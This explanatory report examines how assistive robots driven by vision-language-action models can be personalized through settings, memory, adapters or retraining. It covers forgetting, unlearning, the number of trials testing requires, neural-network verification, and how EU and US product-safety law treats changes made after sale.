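To see whether the robot had kept its general skills, the researchers ran 44 trials with 17 instructions, such as closing a drawer or putting a marker in a cup. The merged network did as well as the original. For the best version, they also mixed some of the original training data into the fine-tuning.

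They don't fully understand why merging works. Merging depends on a suitable α, which they chose by comparing three values in one new setting. If α is too low, the robot barely learns the new task. They also ran only ten trials of each new task per setting, so small differences between methods are weak evidence. Merging helped more when the original network had trained on more data, so a manufacturer with a narrower base policy would probably benefit less.

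A merged network needs to be validated as a new network, because its movements may not fall between those of the two tested networks it was made from, even though its weights do.

### Why another study found little forgetting

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) seems to contradict this concern. The researchers trained two VLAs, π0 and GR00T N1.5, on ten simulated tasks in succession. After each new task, they retested the earlier ones and measured how far success had fallen since the robot first learned them. During training they replayed some data from the earlier tasks. The table shows the average loss in percentage points over three sets of ten tasks:

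| Share of old data replayed | π0 | GR00T N1.5 | Three small networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20% | 0 | 2 | 10 to 26 |
| About 2% | 12 | 18 | 46 to 52 |
| About 0.2% | 58 | 75 | 60 to 78 |

In tests on two sets of tasks, the VLAs lost between 56 and 76 points without any replay. So large VLAs can resist forgetting when their training still includes old tasks, but they forget heavily otherwise. Yadav and colleagues also found that mixing in old data almost always helped preserve general skills.

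Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with preferences. After training on ordinary tasks first and preferences second, their robot completed 52.3% of tasks with no preference attached. Training on both together raised this to 91.0% but lowered the score for motion preferences from 85.4% to 66.1%. Practicing old tasks can therefore make a robot worse at the new request.

The two studies also tested different skills. The study of forgetting retested only the ten tasks in each sequence, all of which the robot had practiced. Yadav and colleagues tested broader skills from the original training, as well as new tasks in unfamiliar settings. A robot could remember all ten practiced tasks perfectly and still lose others it hadn't practiced.

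Size accounts for some of the gap between the VLAs, which had about three billion weights, and the small networks, which had 15 to 26 million. When the researchers trained versions of π0 from scratch, the smallest lost 11 points and the largest lost none. But size cannot explain the difference from RETAIN, because Yadav and colleagues used VLAs from the same family.

Adapters alone did not prevent forgetting either. The researchers used LoRA for the language and action parts of π0, and kept GR00T's vision and language parts frozen, yet both models forgot without replay. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) had more success with LoRA by making the new data resemble the old. They turned a model that answers questions about images into a robot policy, and wrote the robot's movements as text, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters". The model kept over 85% of its original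 performance at answering questions, but this measures general knowledge and doesn't show that an adapter would preserve a robot's physical skills.

Anyone fine-tuning an assistive robot would therefore need examples of its old tasks. Yadav and colleagues note that the original training data may be proprietary, though a manufacturer might agree to supply a small sample. The sample should include behaviors that protect the user, such as slowing down near the face. Otherwise, training the robot to handle a new kind of food could cause it to lose those behaviors.

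### Small trained networks around a frozen policy

Several projects from 2026 leave the VLA frozen and train a small network that corrects its output. *BORA* (2026) writes the result as

A = A_base + λρ

where A_base is the movement the VLA proposes, ρ is the correction from the small network, and λ limits its size. People correct the robot as it works, and the small network learns from those corrections between rounds. In *eRLT* (2026), small networks around the VLA learn from the robot's own successes and failures. This falls between the two strategies, since the tested weights stay the same but new ones help to control the arm.

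Developers have added several protections. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), the correction starts at zero, so the robot initially behaves exactly like the frozen VLA. Later, the software applies a correction only if a second trained network, the critic, predicts that it will improve the outcome. *Robo-ValueRL* (2026) penalizes the small network during training for departing from the actions the frozen policy would have chosen on recorded demonstrations. The critic can be wrong, and the penalty discourages large departures but doesn't prevent them.

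A hard limit on ρ is easier to check. If every number in ρ stays between −1 and 1, no number in the action can change by more than λ. But this does not limit the whole path. If each action moves the hand relative to its current position and λ is 5 mm, the corrections can add up to 10 cm over 20 actions. The VLA also reacts to the new position of the hand, and may then output movements that it would never have made without the correction. A developer would still have to check the complete path or put a safety filter after the correction.

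These corrections mostly teach a robot to succeed at a task, which may take only a small change to a nearly successful movement. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) combines both methods. It first fine-tunes the VLA with adapters for 20,000 training steps, then freezes the result and trains a correction on top. A correction might suit a user who wants the spoon slightly lower. It is less likely to produce the sleeve technique from scratch, because a small limit on the correction's size keeps the robot close to what the VLA already does.

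### Behavior tied to a user's key

Christie and colleagues at Virginia Tech developed PRoP, a method that stores several people's preferences in one network and uses a key to select among them. The key could be a password or something based on the user's face or voice. PRoP is designed to give each user with a key personalized behavior and everyone else the original behavior.

An ordinary layer of a network multiplies its input z by a weight matrix W, adds a list of numbers b, and applies a fixed function f. PRoP changes this to

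z_next = f(W · diag(δ) · z + b)

Here δ is a list of multipliers between −1 and 1, one for each number in z. A small network calculates the multipliers from the key. A multiplier of 0.5 halves the corresponding number, and −1 reverses its sign. Without a key, all the multipliers are 1 and the layer works as usual.

Training pairs the user's key with examples of the behavior they want. It pairs the original behavior with having no key and with other keys, including some that differ from the real one by a single bit. But training also adjusts W, which everyone shares, so the behavior without a key may not exactly match the original. Testers can run the robot again without a key to look for differences, but they cannot try every wrong key. Christie and colleagues calculate that trying every eight-character password once would take more than 500 years, even at a billionth of a second each.

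Adding a user requires more training on the shared weights, which could also affect existing users. In a test with handwritten digits, one network served about 16 users before its performance began to fall. That is more than enough for a household, but the test did not involve moving an arm, and the networks in the simulated robot tests had only about 50,000 to 100,000 weights.

They also tried the method with 12 people from the university, whose average age was 23. Each person ordered a sandwich, and a robot arm assembled it. PRoP had the best average score for matching orders to keys, but was not significantly better than every alternative. A preference note could also store a sandwich order exactly, without any training.

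The key adds privacy. Christie and colleagues point out that anyone who obtains a user's LoRA adapter can run it and watch the personal behavior. This could matter to someone who doesn't want a visitor or the manufacturer to see how the robot washes them.

### Undoing a learned change

How completely a change can be undone depends on where the robot stores it:

| Change | How to undo it | What may remain |
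|---|---|---|
| Setting | Restore the old value | Nothing |
| Preference note | Delete the text | Summaries that a language model wrote from it |
| Separate adapter or correction network | Remove it | Later training that relied on it |
| Behavior behind a key | Delete the key | The behavior, in the shared weights |
| Behavior trained into shared weights | Restore a saved copy or train the behavior away | With a saved copy, nothing, but all later learning is lost. With more training, possibly part of the behavior |

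Removing an adapter exactly undoes its changes only if it is still separate. Suppose a robot learns gentler washing in March and a new way to hold the sponge in June, and the June adapter is trained on top of the March one. If the March adapter were removed, the June adapter would be running on a network it wasn't trained with, so the developer would have to test that combination too.

Some designs give up this separation to save space or combine skills. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) blends one adapter for recent skills with another for older skills. *ResMerge* (2026) trains a small correction for each new task, then merges it with earlier ones. With these designs, an engineer can no longer undo a single user request just by deleting a file.

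Removing a single behavior from shared weights is a research problem called unlearning. *VLA-Forget* (2026) explains that an unwanted behavior can involve the part of a VLA that processes images, the part that connects images to language, and the part that produces actions. For example, a robot may have learned to press hard whenever it sees a blue washcloth. If engineers edit only the vision part, the robot may stop reacting to the blue cloth but still press hard in other situations. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that a robot's skills are closely connected, so editing can also damage useful ones.

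It is also hard to confirm that a behavior is gone. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, π0 needed about 6–10% of the original training steps to relearn tasks it seemed to have forgotten, while a small network usually needed more steps than it had the first time. So a large network may keep much of a behavior that it no longer shows. The researchers restored the skills by training on the old data again, so this doesn't mean that an unwanted behavior would return by itself. But if the behavior did not appear in a few tests after unlearning, that would be weak evidence that later training could not revive it.

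For an assistive robot, the safest arrangement is to keep the original weights and store each learned change separately. If the robot starts to frighten its user, a caregiver can then switch back to the tested version without waiting for an engineer to find the cause.

### Needs that only new weights have met

The clearest evidence for fine-tuning concerns how a large VLA moves the robot. Adding "high" to the instruction barely raised the robot's path, and π0.5 mostly did not follow requests about motion and grip until Li and colleagues fine-tuned it. Overwriting signals inside the network also needs no training, but it did not reliably raise the path in Tcheng and Zhu's tests either, and when the overwriting was stronger, the robot almost never completed a task.

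But this need partly results from using one large network. In a system built from separate skills, carrying height could be an ordinary setting, and a motion planner could keep the arm away from the stove. Of the ten requests that FEAST could not meet, retraining might help with four at most.

Fine-tuning also has an advantage when a caregiver can supply many demonstrations, as Sridhar and colleagues found when they combined it with retrieval. The advantage may be greatest for soft materials and bodies that move during contact, where replaying a recording works poorly. Dressing someone whose hand clenches is a plausible example, but none of these studies tested anything like it. Yadav and colleagues needed 50 to 100 demonstrations per task, and a user with a painful arm may not tolerate 50 attempts with a sleeve.

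There is less evidence that fine-tuning can learn habits people cannot describe. Li and colleagues tested only preferences they could state in words and score automatically. Tcheng and Zhu had to define carrying height with a formula before they could train for it. A network can imitate details that nobody named, but it may also imitate unintended ones, such as the caregiver's hurry on a busy morning.

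None of these studies let disabled people compare a retrained robot with one that had adjustable settings. Most involved no users. The 15 people in Li and colleagues' survey only rated how plausible the preferences were and how human-like the demonstrations looked. A useful comparison would give the same people both versions for several weeks and record how often each one succeeded and how often it surprised them. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether users would accept a less predictable robot in return for better help with dressing or eating.

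## How much testing a bounded change needs

Testers can't tell from new weights which movements have changed, so in principle they have to test every retrained network again. A frozen network with a few settings also needs testing, but a developer can do it once, before any user chooses their settings. How much this helps depends on how many combinations of settings there are, how rare failures have to be, and whether the tests represent real use.

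### From 576 combinations to nine runs

FEAST's settings for picking up food (speed, waiting time and confirmation) have 3 × 96 × 2 = 576 combinations. If testers try only three of the waiting times (5, 50 and 100 seconds), there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations to test.

Pairwise testing reduces the number further by requiring only that every two values of different settings occur together at least once. Speed and waiting time alone form nine pairs, so at least nine runs are necessary, and nine are enough. Each cell in this table is one run and gives the confirmation setting:

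| Speed | Wait of 5 s | Wait of 50 s | Wait of 100 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | On | Off | On |
| Medium | Off | On | On |
| High | On | On | Off |

Every row and column contains both "on" and "off", so the runs cover all the pairs. But no run combines high speed, the shortest wait and no confirmation, which is probably the combination most likely to startle someone. The nine runs would reveal a fault that any two of these values cause together, but not one that requires all three.

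Such faults are a minority in ordinary software. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page by the US standards agency NIST, one or two factors cause most failures, and nearly all involve at most six. The Engineer's *NIST updates debugging software* says that two interacting variables trigger 70 to 95% of failures. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* says that pairwise tests can find 50 to 97% of faults, and mentions a medical device error that involved four factors. An archived NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

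With three settings, testers may as well run all 18 combinations. Pairwise testing is more useful when there are more settings. Ten settings with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but fewer than 20 runs can cover every pair of values from different settings. NIST recommends going further and covering every combination of values for any four to six settings.

The user's posture and surroundings are factors too. A fault might appear only at high speed, with no confirmation, when the user is reclining in dim light. Testers who ran all 18 combinations with a seated volunteer in a bright laboratory would miss it.

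Each combination also needs more than one run, because a robot can pick up one strawberry and drop the next under identical settings, whereas ordinary software usually gives the same result for the same input.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

If a robot fails with probability p, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need enough trials that a robot with exactly that rate would pass at most 5% of the time:

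0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below a given limit takes 3 divided by that limit in trials, with no failures. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, that is about 3,000 trials, or about 4,740 if one trial fails. Small tests therefore provide little evidence about rare failures. Nine pairwise runs without a failure would show only that the rate is below 28%. CarryOn's filter prevented contact in all 20 trials, which is still compatible with a contact rate of up to 14%.

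| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time at one trial per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 208 days |

If someone takes 30 bites at each of three meals a day, a robot that fails once in 1,000 bites will fail about once every 11 days. That rate is tolerable for dropped food but not for a fork hitting an eye. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, point out that very high-risk systems would need more testing than is feasible. To prevent rare injuries, developers therefore have to rely mainly on protections such as force limits, which they can test separately.

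Testing all 18 combinations at 3,000 trials each takes 54,000 trials, or about five weeks of continuous testing at one trial per minute. Those tests cover every user who chooses among the combinations. If a manufacturer instead retrained the network for each user and tested each version to the same standard, it would need 54,000 trials for 18 users and 3 million for a thousand. Each further retraining as a user's illness progressed would add another 3,000. These figures favor retraining because they assume that each new network has only one combination of settings. If users could still choose among all 18, each network would need 54,000 trials.

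If a developer spread 3,000 trials over the 18 combinations, about 167 each, and no trial failed, the average failure rate would be below 1 in 1,000. But one combination could still fail 18 times in 1,000 if the others never did, and a user who had chosen it would face that higher rate at every bite.

When testers check each combination separately, each result has a 5% risk of passing a combination that is too unreliable, and these risks add up across the 18 results. To be 95% confident about all 18 at once, testers would need about 5,900 trials per combination, or about 106,000 in total. The same correction applies to 18 retrained networks, so it doesn't change the comparison.

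### Untested values, homes and words

Tests at 5, 50 and 100 seconds are evidence about a 41-second wait only if the robot's behavior changes smoothly between the tested times. That is a reasonable assumption if the arm stays still during the wait, unless the software contains a threshold, such as a one-minute limit after which a camera switches off. Engineers can look for thresholds in the code.

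Settings that affect movement are riskier. When CarryOn lowered its grasp height for a sauce bottle from 110 to 105 mm, the robot went from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. With the common form of movement primitive, moving the goal by 2 cm could shift the path by 10 cm. A developer can avoid the problem by offering only values that testers have tried, such as three waiting times instead of 96. Users lose little if those three are well chosen.

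Differences between users' homes and bodies are harder to deal with. Three thousand bites by one volunteer at one table are not independent evidence about other people. If testers added three postures, three plate heights and two levels of light, the 18 combinations of settings would become 324 situations, and testing each one 3,000 times would take 972,000 trials. They could instead vary the conditions at random within the original 54,000 trials. That would establish an average failure rate for each combination of settings, but someone who always eats in bed might face a much higher rate.

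A personal network only has to work for one body in one home, which is a point in favor of retraining. But running 3,000 trials with that person would be difficult. At 90 bites a day, the trials would take about 33 days, and the person would be eating every meal with a robot that had not yet passed its tests. Most trials would have to use a manikin or a simulation, and someone would have to check how closely it resembled the user.

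Testers can't test every possible preference note. They can test a random sample, but the result applies only to users who write in similar ways, which may exclude someone whose slurred speech causes transcription errors. Stored photographs and demonstrations have the same problem, and a robot may also retrieve the wrong one. The savings in the example therefore apply to short lists of settings and to decision trees that end in those settings, but not to every method that keeps the weights frozen.

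### Proving limits on a network's output

A mathematical proof can cover every value in a range, including those nobody tested. Suppose a small network sets an arm's speed from its distance to the face, and engineers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 5 cm/s when the distance is below 10 cm. A verification tool goes through the network layer by layer, calculating upper and lower bounds on each layer's output for all distances below 10 cm. If the upper bound at the last layer is 4 cm/s, the property is proved. If it is 7 cm/s, the result is undecided, because the bound may be higher than any speed the network can produce.

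Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example of how this happens. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer calculates

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂

so both results lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds them. The sum is 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2. But the simplest method, interval bound propagation, treats y₁ and y₂ as unrelated and arrives at −4 to 4. Such errors can grow with every layer. Better methods express each limit in terms of the original inputs, so the x₂ terms cancel. If the limits are still too loose, the tool splits the range of inputs and calculates each part separately, which can take exponentially long.

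Tools for verifying neural networks now work quite well on standard problems. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. However, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, so engineers should check an important proof with a second tool.

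The competition's networks had between about 100 and 138 million weights, but the larger ones came with much narrower questions:

| Network | Weights | Inputs the proof has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for simple control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within set bounds, described by 2 to 6 numbers |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One image, with each pixel value changed by up to 1/255 of its range |
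| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | One view, with camera movements as small as 0.01 mm |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | One image, with changes to between one and all of its pixels |

Engineers can prove how a tiny network will behave in all the situations it may face, but for a large network they can only do so for slight variations of one situation. A guarantee that holds while the camera moves 0.01 mm would not cover a caregiver tilting the bed.

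Corsi and colleagues judge vision-language-action models (VLAs), which have billions of weights, to be far beyond current tools. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends certified limits to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, but the three-billion-weight VLAs in the studies of forgetting are more than 20 times larger. Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin reduced peak memory use by 34–39% on some networks by splitting the weights between two graphics processors, but the extra numbers that the search stores for each neuron then became the main limit.

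Another difficulty is stating what to prove, which more memory would not solve. A verification tool needs a numerical definition of the permitted inputs, and nobody has one for "every camera image of a person leaning back". When developers cannot obtain a proof, they can use software to search for inputs that cause a failure, which is called falsification. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe it as effective for finding bugs, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that there are none.

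Corsi and colleagues avoid the size problem by splitting the robot's program in two. A large controller reads the images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small safety module. The module also receives readings such as the distances to nearby obstacles and chooses the final action. It has only two layers of 32 units, so a tool can check it for every permitted list, including any the controller produces in error. Where the tool cannot certify the module, a separate check replaces unsafe actions while the robot runs. In simulation, this combination produced no safety violations.

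This is attractive for personalization because no preference note or retrieved demonstration could invalidate the proof, as long as it reached the module only through those numbers. But the tool's certificate allows for a small chance of error, and the experiments involved driving and walking robots that had to avoid obstacles or stay within boundaries. A feeding robot, by contrast, has to approach the face, and it can't tell from distance readings that a sauce contains peanuts.

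### When a retrained network may need fewer tests

The estimate of 3,000 trials for each retrained network assumes that nothing from the earlier tests still applies. That may be too pessimistic if engineers can limit what the retraining changes. (The law may still require a new assessment.)

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate how far each weight can move before a network might break a stated requirement. The result is a box around the tested weights θ. After each training step, the software puts any weight that has left the box back on its edge:

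θ′ ← clip(θ′, θ − α, θ + α)

Here α gives the permitted change for each weight. The requirement holds everywhere in the box, so it also holds for the retrained network, whatever data the training used.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies this to a simple game in which a program must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. The researchers trained the program on one map, retrained it on another and then tested it on the first again. After ordinary retraining, it avoided the holes on the first map in only 10% of runs and never reached the goal. When retraining kept the weights in the box, it avoided the holes in every run and reached the goal in 90%. Both versions mastered the new map. In a second game, ordinary retraining caused no unsafe runs, so the box is not always necessary.

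The game has a small number of positions, and the researchers could list every dangerous move. A robot arm moves continuously and works from camera images, so no such list exists. The guarantee also covers only the old task. In a home, it might establish that the robot still slows down near the face in the situations tested earlier, but not that a newly learned way to pull on a sleeve is safe.

Deep networks are a further problem because the calculated limits get looser with each layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers may end up with almost no room to change. In one of their image tests, they retrained only the last layer. Their requirements were also much less strict than 1 in 1,000. They measured average accuracy on a sample, and their formula for the sampling error is

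√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

where N is the number of test examples and β the accepted risk of being wrong. With 3,000 examples and a 5% risk, the margin is 2.2 percentage points, 22 times the failure rate in question.

*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes proofs that a change to a model's weights stayed within an agreed size or form, such as a low-rank adapter. An auditor could use such a proof to confirm that a manufacturer did only the retraining it had declared. But the auditor would learn little about the model's behavior, because even a small adapter can change behavior a great deal, as Tcheng and Zhu's did.

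*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) instead compares outputs to prove that a network behaves like the original after engineers have removed parts of it and retrained the rest. A personalized network is supposed to behave differently in some situations, so engineers would have to prove equivalence only for the others. That could greatly reduce retesting, but engineers would have to specify exactly which situations are which, and the networks would have to be small enough for the tools to handle.

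### What users can predict

Even a robot that passes all these tests can surprise its user, because the tests compare its behavior with a specification, not with what that particular person expects. When FEAST applied Whitneck's button to all three tools, every new value was permitted, but she had expected only the drink to change. A robot can also be predictable but unpleasant, as it may be if it always approaches at eye level.

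People differ in how much control they want. One participant in the interviews by Jenamani and colleagues said that pressing a switch and then waiting for something to happen would feel like losing control. Another wanted the robot to choose bites by itself when other people were present. FEAST's developers aimed to meet all five levels of an IEEE transparency standard, which range from a manual to continuous explanations. The fourth level requires answers to "what if" questions, which could help users predict the effect of a setting before they change it, if the language model answers correctly.

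Experiments with computer menus offer some evidence on whether the user or the system should make the changes. Findlater and McGrenere compared fixed menus, menus that rearranged themselves and menus that users arranged, according to the summary in *Say It or Grab It?* (2026). People were faster with the menus they had arranged than with the self-adapting ones, and most preferred their own arrangement. In other studies, Gajos and colleagues found that the benefit of automatic adaptation depended largely on how accurate and predictable it was.

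This supports letting users adjust an assistive robot themselves, but only indirectly. A misplaced menu item wastes a second or two, while an unexpected arm movement can frighten or hurt someone, so predictability probably matters more for robots. But adjusting an interface takes effort, and each change takes more effort for a person who controls a screen by mouth or tires quickly than for the typical menu user. Automatic adaptation could be worth some loss of predictability for that person, especially for choices such as sauces.

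A robot can adapt automatically without retraining, as Coloring Between the Lines and CarryOn do, and a user could request a retrained network, try it out and decide whether to keep it. Frozen weights alone therefore don't determine how much testing a change needs. None of the studies of these robots compared user-made changes with automatic ones over weeks of use.

Researchers could measure predictability directly by asking users, before each movement, where the arm will stop or whether it will wait for them. The calculation for failures applies here too. If a user made 59 independent predictions and all were correct, researchers could be 95% confident that the robot would surprise that person less than 5% of the time under the same conditions. At 90 bites a day, the test would take less than a day, although the user would have to answer a question before every bite. Researchers would have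 to repeat the test after changing the settings, because a person who can predict the robot at low speed may misjudge it at high speed.

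## How product safety law treats changes made after sale

Some changes made to a robot after sale require a new assessment. Under both EU and US rules, whether a change requires one depends more on whether the manufacturer planned for it and assessed its risks before selling the robot than on whether it involves retraining. Neither set of rules uses the distinction between frozen and retrained networks to decide when a new assessment is required.

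Four changes can be compared under each set of rules: a user picks a new speed within the permitted range, the robot records a new place for a mug, a caregiver stores a new washing stroke, and a company fine-tunes the network on one user's data. None of these cases appears in the rules, so applying the rules to them takes interpretation.

### When an assistive robot is a medical device

Whether EU law treats an assistive robot as a medical device depends mainly on the purpose for which the manufacturer sells it. The Medical Device Regulation covers products intended for a medical purpose, which can include compensating for a disability. A robotic arm sold to feed people who cannot lift a fork would therefore probably be a medical device, while the same arm sold as kitchen help for anyone probably would not.

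Intended use also matters under US law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a category for "daily activity assist devices", which includes eating and dressing aids intended for medical purposes. These devices are exempt from review before sale unless they use fundamentally different technology from others in the category. The category describes adapted utensils, so it is unclear whether a robot arm controlled by a neural network would qualify. A manufacturer can ask the FDA how it would classify a particular robot.

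In the EU, a robot that is not a medical device will usually count as a machine. The main law for machines is the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on Machinery* (2023), or Machinery Regulation. It excludes some household appliances but does not define "household appliance", so whether the regulation covers a robot that only helps in the kitchen is debatable. Where a more specific EU law covers the same risk, that law applies instead.

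The Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, as the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Until then, manufacturers must follow the 2006 Machinery Directive.

### A defined task and movement space

The Machinery Regulation has special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", but its list of definitions does not include that phrase. A robot whose network keeps training in the user's home seems to fit that description. A robot with a frozen network and a growing memory might fit too, since its behavior changes with experience. A robot whose user only chooses among three speeds probably does not.

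For self-evolving machines, the European Union requires that:

- the robot does not act beyond its "defined task and movement space"
- someone can correct the robot at any time to keep it safe
- software that performs a safety function can record its safety-related decisions, and the data remain available for a year
- where relevant, the robot tells its operator in an understandable way what it is going to do and why

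The last requirement concerns whether users can predict what the robot will do. A text summary like FEAST's might help meet it, but only if the summary is correct.

The manufacturer defines the robot's task and the space it can work in. For a washing robot, the task might be wiping the arms, and the space might exclude the area around the face. A bad demonstration then couldn't send the cloth to the user's mouth. But the robot could still press with 10 newtons on someone whose limit is 6, because neither the task nor the space limits how hard it presses.

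Another requirement, which applies to all machines, covers that case. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. The control system must prevent any change to settings or rules that could create a hazard, whether the operator or the robot makes the change, and even while the robot is learning. In the notation used earlier, no value of m in the permitted set M may create a hazard. This is close to a legal requirement for bounded adaptation, except that it also allows the weights to change.

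The regulation also gives manufacturers a reason to offer personalization. They have to allow for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina, and avoid letting the machine set the work rate. A feeding robot with only one pace would be hard to reconcile with those principles.

The law requires the machine to collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. If a speed setting counts as configuration, the robot would have to log each change a user makes to it. The log could also help a caregiver find out why the robot has started to behave differently.

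### Substantial modifications

The Machinery Regulation defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change after sale that meets three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

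Anyone who makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the safety requirements. They also take on the manufacturer's obligations, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *New rules for machinery products* (2023).

A new speed within the planned range does not meet the first condition, so it is not a substantial modification. A dealer might instead change the limits of a range on a robot already sold, for example by lowering the minimum distance from the mouth, as an experimenter did for Whitneck. If the manufacturer had not planned for this, the change would meet the first condition and perhaps the second. It would meet the third only if the robot then needed new protection, such as an additional force sensor that stops the arm. An unplanned change can therefore increase a risk without counting as substantial.

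Manufacturers can also plan for retraining. Their risk assessment should cover software updates they foresee at the time of sale and hazards from the intended evolution of the robot's behavior. If the assessment covers a particular kind of fine-tuning, carrying it out as planned would not be a substantial modification.

Stored demonstrations are harder to classify. A manufacturer that lets caregivers record washing strokes foresees that they will make recordings, but not what each one will contain. The regulation does not specify how precisely the manufacturer must foresee a change. On a cautious reading, a recording counts as foreseen only if it stays within limits on speed, force and place that the manufacturer has assessed.

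The European Commission was still preparing its official guide to these rules in November 2025, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, lists working groups on substantial modification and on safety functions that use AI.

### When an outside body has to assess the robot

Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that need an outside assessor. Two of them concern self-evolving machine learning that ensures a safety function.

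So it matters which part of the robot learns. A network that determines when the arm must stop performs a safety function, but one that selects a washing stroke may not. A manufacturer might avoid an outside assessment by personalizing only the stroke network and keeping the safety network frozen. Regulators would have to accept that the stroke network has no safety function and that a frozen safety network is not self-evolving.

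In their *Joint industry position*, manufacturers' associations asked the Commission to postpone the outside assessments until at least 24 months after its guide had settled the topic. The European trade union confederation ETUC opposed the delay, and the EU's 2026 amendments to the Machinery Regulation do not include it.

### The AI Act and systems that keep learning

Those amendments are part of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, and mainly changes the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Without it, machines with high-risk AI would have had to meet the requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus removes most of the AI Act's requirements for these machines and instructs the Commission to add equivalent ones to the Machinery Regulation. The new requirements must apply by August 2, 2028,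 and EUROGIP notes that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

Medical devices remain under the AI Act, but the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk rules for them by a year, also to August 2, 2028. A device is high-risk if it needs an outside assessment and the AI is either the device itself or a safety component. A feeding arm in the lowest class of medical devices would probably not be high-risk, because manufacturers generally assess devices in that class themselves.

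The European Union also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only provides assistance or convenience, unless its failure would endanger someone. A VLA that moves a fork toward a user's mouth would still count. A record of the mug's location probably would not, though a record of the user's allergies might.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider, usually the manufacturer, did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Unlike under the Machinery Regulation, the change doesn't have to make a new guard or protective device necessary. An unplanned fine-tuning could therefore be substantial under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation.

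Article 43(4) of the AI Act has a specific rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the first conformity assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. The Omnibus left this rule unchanged. However, Article 43 is not among the provisions that the Commission has to reflect in the Machinery Regulation. A robot sold as a machine may therefore have to rely on that regulation's own exception for changes the manufacturer foresaw or planned.

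The AI Act does not specify whether a robot with frozen weights counts as continuing to learn when it stores a new object location or demonstration. This may matter little if the provider has documented the memory and its limits, because a planned change is not a substantial modification in either case.

Providers also have to reduce the risk that a learning system's biased outputs become its later inputs. For example, a robot might often serve mashed potato because it is easy to scoop, record each finished portion as a sign that the user likes it, and then serve mashed potato even more often. This could happen whether the robot adapts through memory or retraining.

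For robot models already on the market before August 2, 2028, the high-risk rules will apply only if their design changes significantly after that date. The European Union explains that further units of an unchanged model can still be sold without new certification. A user's choice of speed does not appear to be a design change, but the text is unclear about whether new weights for one user would be.

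### Change control plans in the United States

FDA lets manufacturers describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews with the application to sell the device. If FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new application. The current guidance for devices with AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which follows an earlier version from December 2024.

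According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, FDA recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. A plan for fine-tuning a feeding robot might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain only the network that chooses the fork's angle, using recordings of one user's meals. Speed and force limits stay the same |
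| Method | Test the new network on a manikin with both old and new foods. Reject it if it exceeds a force limit or picks up less than 80% of bites |
| Impact | The robot may get worse at foods missing from the recordings. The caregiver can restore the old weights |

A plan may also cover changes that differ between devices because patients differ, which makes it possible in principle to authorize retraining for individual users.

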